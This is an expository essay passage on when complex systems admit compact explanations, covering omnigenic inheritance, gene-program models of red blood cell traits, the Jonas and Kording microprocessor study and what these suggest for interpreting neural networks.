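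There is nevertheless a very short account of how such traits pass from parents to offspring. The statistician R. A. Fisher showed in 1918 that a trait affected by many genes will follow a bell curve, for much the same reason that a gas has a steady pressure. Animal breeders use a one-line rule:

average gain in offspring = heritability × average advantage of the parents

If the heritability of weight is 0.4 and a farmer breeds only from animals 10 kilograms heavier than average, the offspring should be about 4 kilograms heavier than average. The farmer can predict this without knowing which genes affect weight. But the rule doesn't explain how any gene affects weight, so it doesn't help someone looking for a drug that changes weight.

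Boyle and colleagues proposed the "omnigenic" model to explain why so many genes affect a trait. In the model, a modest number of core genes affect the trait directly. Cells' regulatory networks are so interconnected that almost every other gene active in the relevant tissue slightly affects the core genes. These other genes are called peripheral genes. If there are 100 peripheral genes for each core gene, and a core gene contributes as much to the variation as 40 peripheral ones, the core genes account for only 40/140 of the variation, or 29%. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) later formalized the model mathematically in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*.

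One rival explanation, that diseases have many causes because they combine many processes, can be at most part of the answer. Diabetes, for example, does depend on both body fat and the cells that make insulin. But *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* found that a huge number of variants can affect even a simple trait such as the level of urate, a waste product. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* (Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun, 2025) reports that core genes account for only about 30% of heritability even for traits as simple as the level of one substance.

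Ratajczak and colleagues also looked for signs that peripheral genes act through core ones. They used a machine-learning system to identify likely core genes for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, and examined experiments in which researchers had raised or lowered the activity of other genes. About a third of these changes affected the core genes differently from the peripheral genes, which wasn't true of randomly chosen genes. This fits the omnigenic model. However, their simulations suggested that core genes often interact, so the effect of changing two isn't the sum of their separate effects. The simulations came from another trained network, so this finding needs to be tested in the laboratory.

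If many causes act through a few pathways, a compact explanation can describe the pathways and leave out most of the causes. Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025) tried this for red blood cell traits in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*. They combined two sources of evidence. One was a set of estimates, from about 450,000 people, of how a trait changes when a copy of a gene doesn't work. The other was an experiment on a line of leukemia cells in which researchers had reduced the activity of every active gene, one gene per cell. In Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease*, Ota compares the earlier state of knowledge to a map with a starting point and a destination but no roads between them.

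The researchers thought an accurate map of every gene's effect on every other gene would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build from the available data. They instead grouped the genes into 60 "programs", sets of genes whose activity rises and falls together. Their simplified diagram for the amount of hemoglobin in a red blood cell has three main processes: making hemoglobin, cell division, and autophagy, in which a cell breaks down its own parts. The diagram correctly predicted whether a gene raises or lowers that amount for 43 of 59 important genes, compared with about 30 expected from random guessing.

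This is a success for a short account of a system with thousands of interacting parts, although it predicts only the direction of each effect, not its size. A program's label can also mislead. One program contains genes involved in the phase of cell division when a cell copies its DNA. Genes that switch this program on tend to raise the amount of hemoglobin, but the genes in the program tend to lower it. Anyone who explained the trait by the program's name alone would get the direction of effect wrong for one of these groups. A researcher who labels a feature in a neural network and assumes that everything connected with it has the same effect could make the same mistake.

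The structure of gene networks may make simple descriptions of them easier to find. Aguirre, Spence and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory network topology and the genetic architecture of gene expression*, simulated thousands of artificial gene networks and compared them with data from human blood. The best matches had groups of closely connected genes and a few hubs that regulate many others. Aguirre and colleagues infer that genes have fewer regulators, and share them more often, than geneticists had thought. A description can cover a hub once and then refer back to it, so it can be much shorter than a list of every connection. The researchers simplified the simulated networks, for example by giving every regulator the same strength, so the result is more suggestive than conclusive.

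The omnigenic model remains uncertain. Boyle and colleagues left open whether dividing genes into core and peripheral is useful at all, and said some diseases may have no core genes. For such diseases, the best explanation might concern the overall state of a cell.

### Testing brain science on a computer chip

Neuroscientists don't know the right explanation of a brain, so they can't easily tell whether their methods would find it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods on a system that people already understand, the MOS 6502 processor from early home computers and game consoles. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made it possible to simulate every one.

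Engineers can explain this processor at several levels. It repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. One part adds numbers. It is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A circuit that adds two binary digits outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and carries 1 if both are. Engineering students learn all of this, although nobody needs to remember what each transistor does.

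Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviors of a microprocessor. They recorded the activity of its transistors while each game started up, then analyzed the recordings as neuroscientists would analyze recordings from a brain.

First they disabled one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to the brain. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of 1,565 others had no effect. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, because they carry out simple steps, such as addition, that only that game happened to need while it was starting. A careless researcher might have wrongly concluded that some transistors were specialized for Donkey Kong.

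Other methods also found patterns without explaining the chip:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed to track brightness closely | The ones examined had no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that looked like brain waves | They are side effects of the computation |
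| Use one region's past to predict another's future | Some real connections | It missed others, such as the accumulator's effect on the registers during Pitfall |
| Summarize all the transistors with six signals | Signals that matched the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Both are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

Jonas and Kording found that most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, which suggests treating them as independent, like molecules in a gas. But their predictions about groups of 64 transistors failed badly when they assumed independence.

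The chip has a short explanation, and standard methods with almost unlimited data didn't find it. So a method's failure to explain a neural network is weak evidence that no compact explanation exists. But the experiment also casts doubt on interpretability methods that resemble the ones it tested, such as disabling neurons, looking for inputs that activate them and searching for a few directions that summarize a layer. A sparse autoencoder whose features match familiar concepts might have found the equivalent of the clock signal, which is real but explains little of the computation.

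Jonas and Kording think the damage experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Gao and colleagues did something like this when they studied how small language models close a quotation mark. Jonas and Kording also suggest testing methods on systems people already understand, much as interpretability researchers now test theirs on models with secret goals.

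Jonas and Kording add that a correct guess about the structure would be reasonably easy to test. That may be true of a chip whose designers can confirm the answer, but when Méloux and colleagues tested two conflicting algorithms on a tiny network, both passed.

A small team designed the processor in separate modules, so the experiment also doesn't show that a trained network has a similar explanation.

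### Which of these conditions neural networks meet

Each of these systems has some property that makes a short account possible, or at least makes the system easier to calculate:

| Helpful property | Example | Do trained networks have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The parts are alike and nearly independent | Gases | No, because training gives neurons different roles and makes their weights depend on one another |
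| Only a few combinations of settings matter | Diffusion | Partly: many directions in the weights hardly affect average error, but some of them store rare facts |
| The same rules apply everywhere, and most effects are local | Weather | Partly: a language model reuses its weights at every position, but distant words can interact |
| Many causes act through a few pathways | Red blood cells | In some narrow tasks; nobody knows whether this holds for a whole large model |
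| People designed the levels of organization | Processors | No, although researchers have found some levels, as in the detection of curves |

Networks don't need all of these properties to have a short explanation. The transistors in a processor aren't interchangeable, and their activity is far from independent, yet the processor has an excellent short explanation. Lillicrap and Kording's objection therefore rules out one way of finding a compact explanation, but it doesn't show that there are no others.

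A network might also have a simple description because it has learned about something simple. Researchers trained a language model called OthelloGPT only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board, which has just 64 squares, each empty, black or white. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) treats this as a possible case of a network finding a coarse-grained model for itself, but considers the evidence weak that OthelloGPT uses this representation to predict legal moves. If it does, the rules of Othello would explain much of what it computes. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for everything a general language model learns about.
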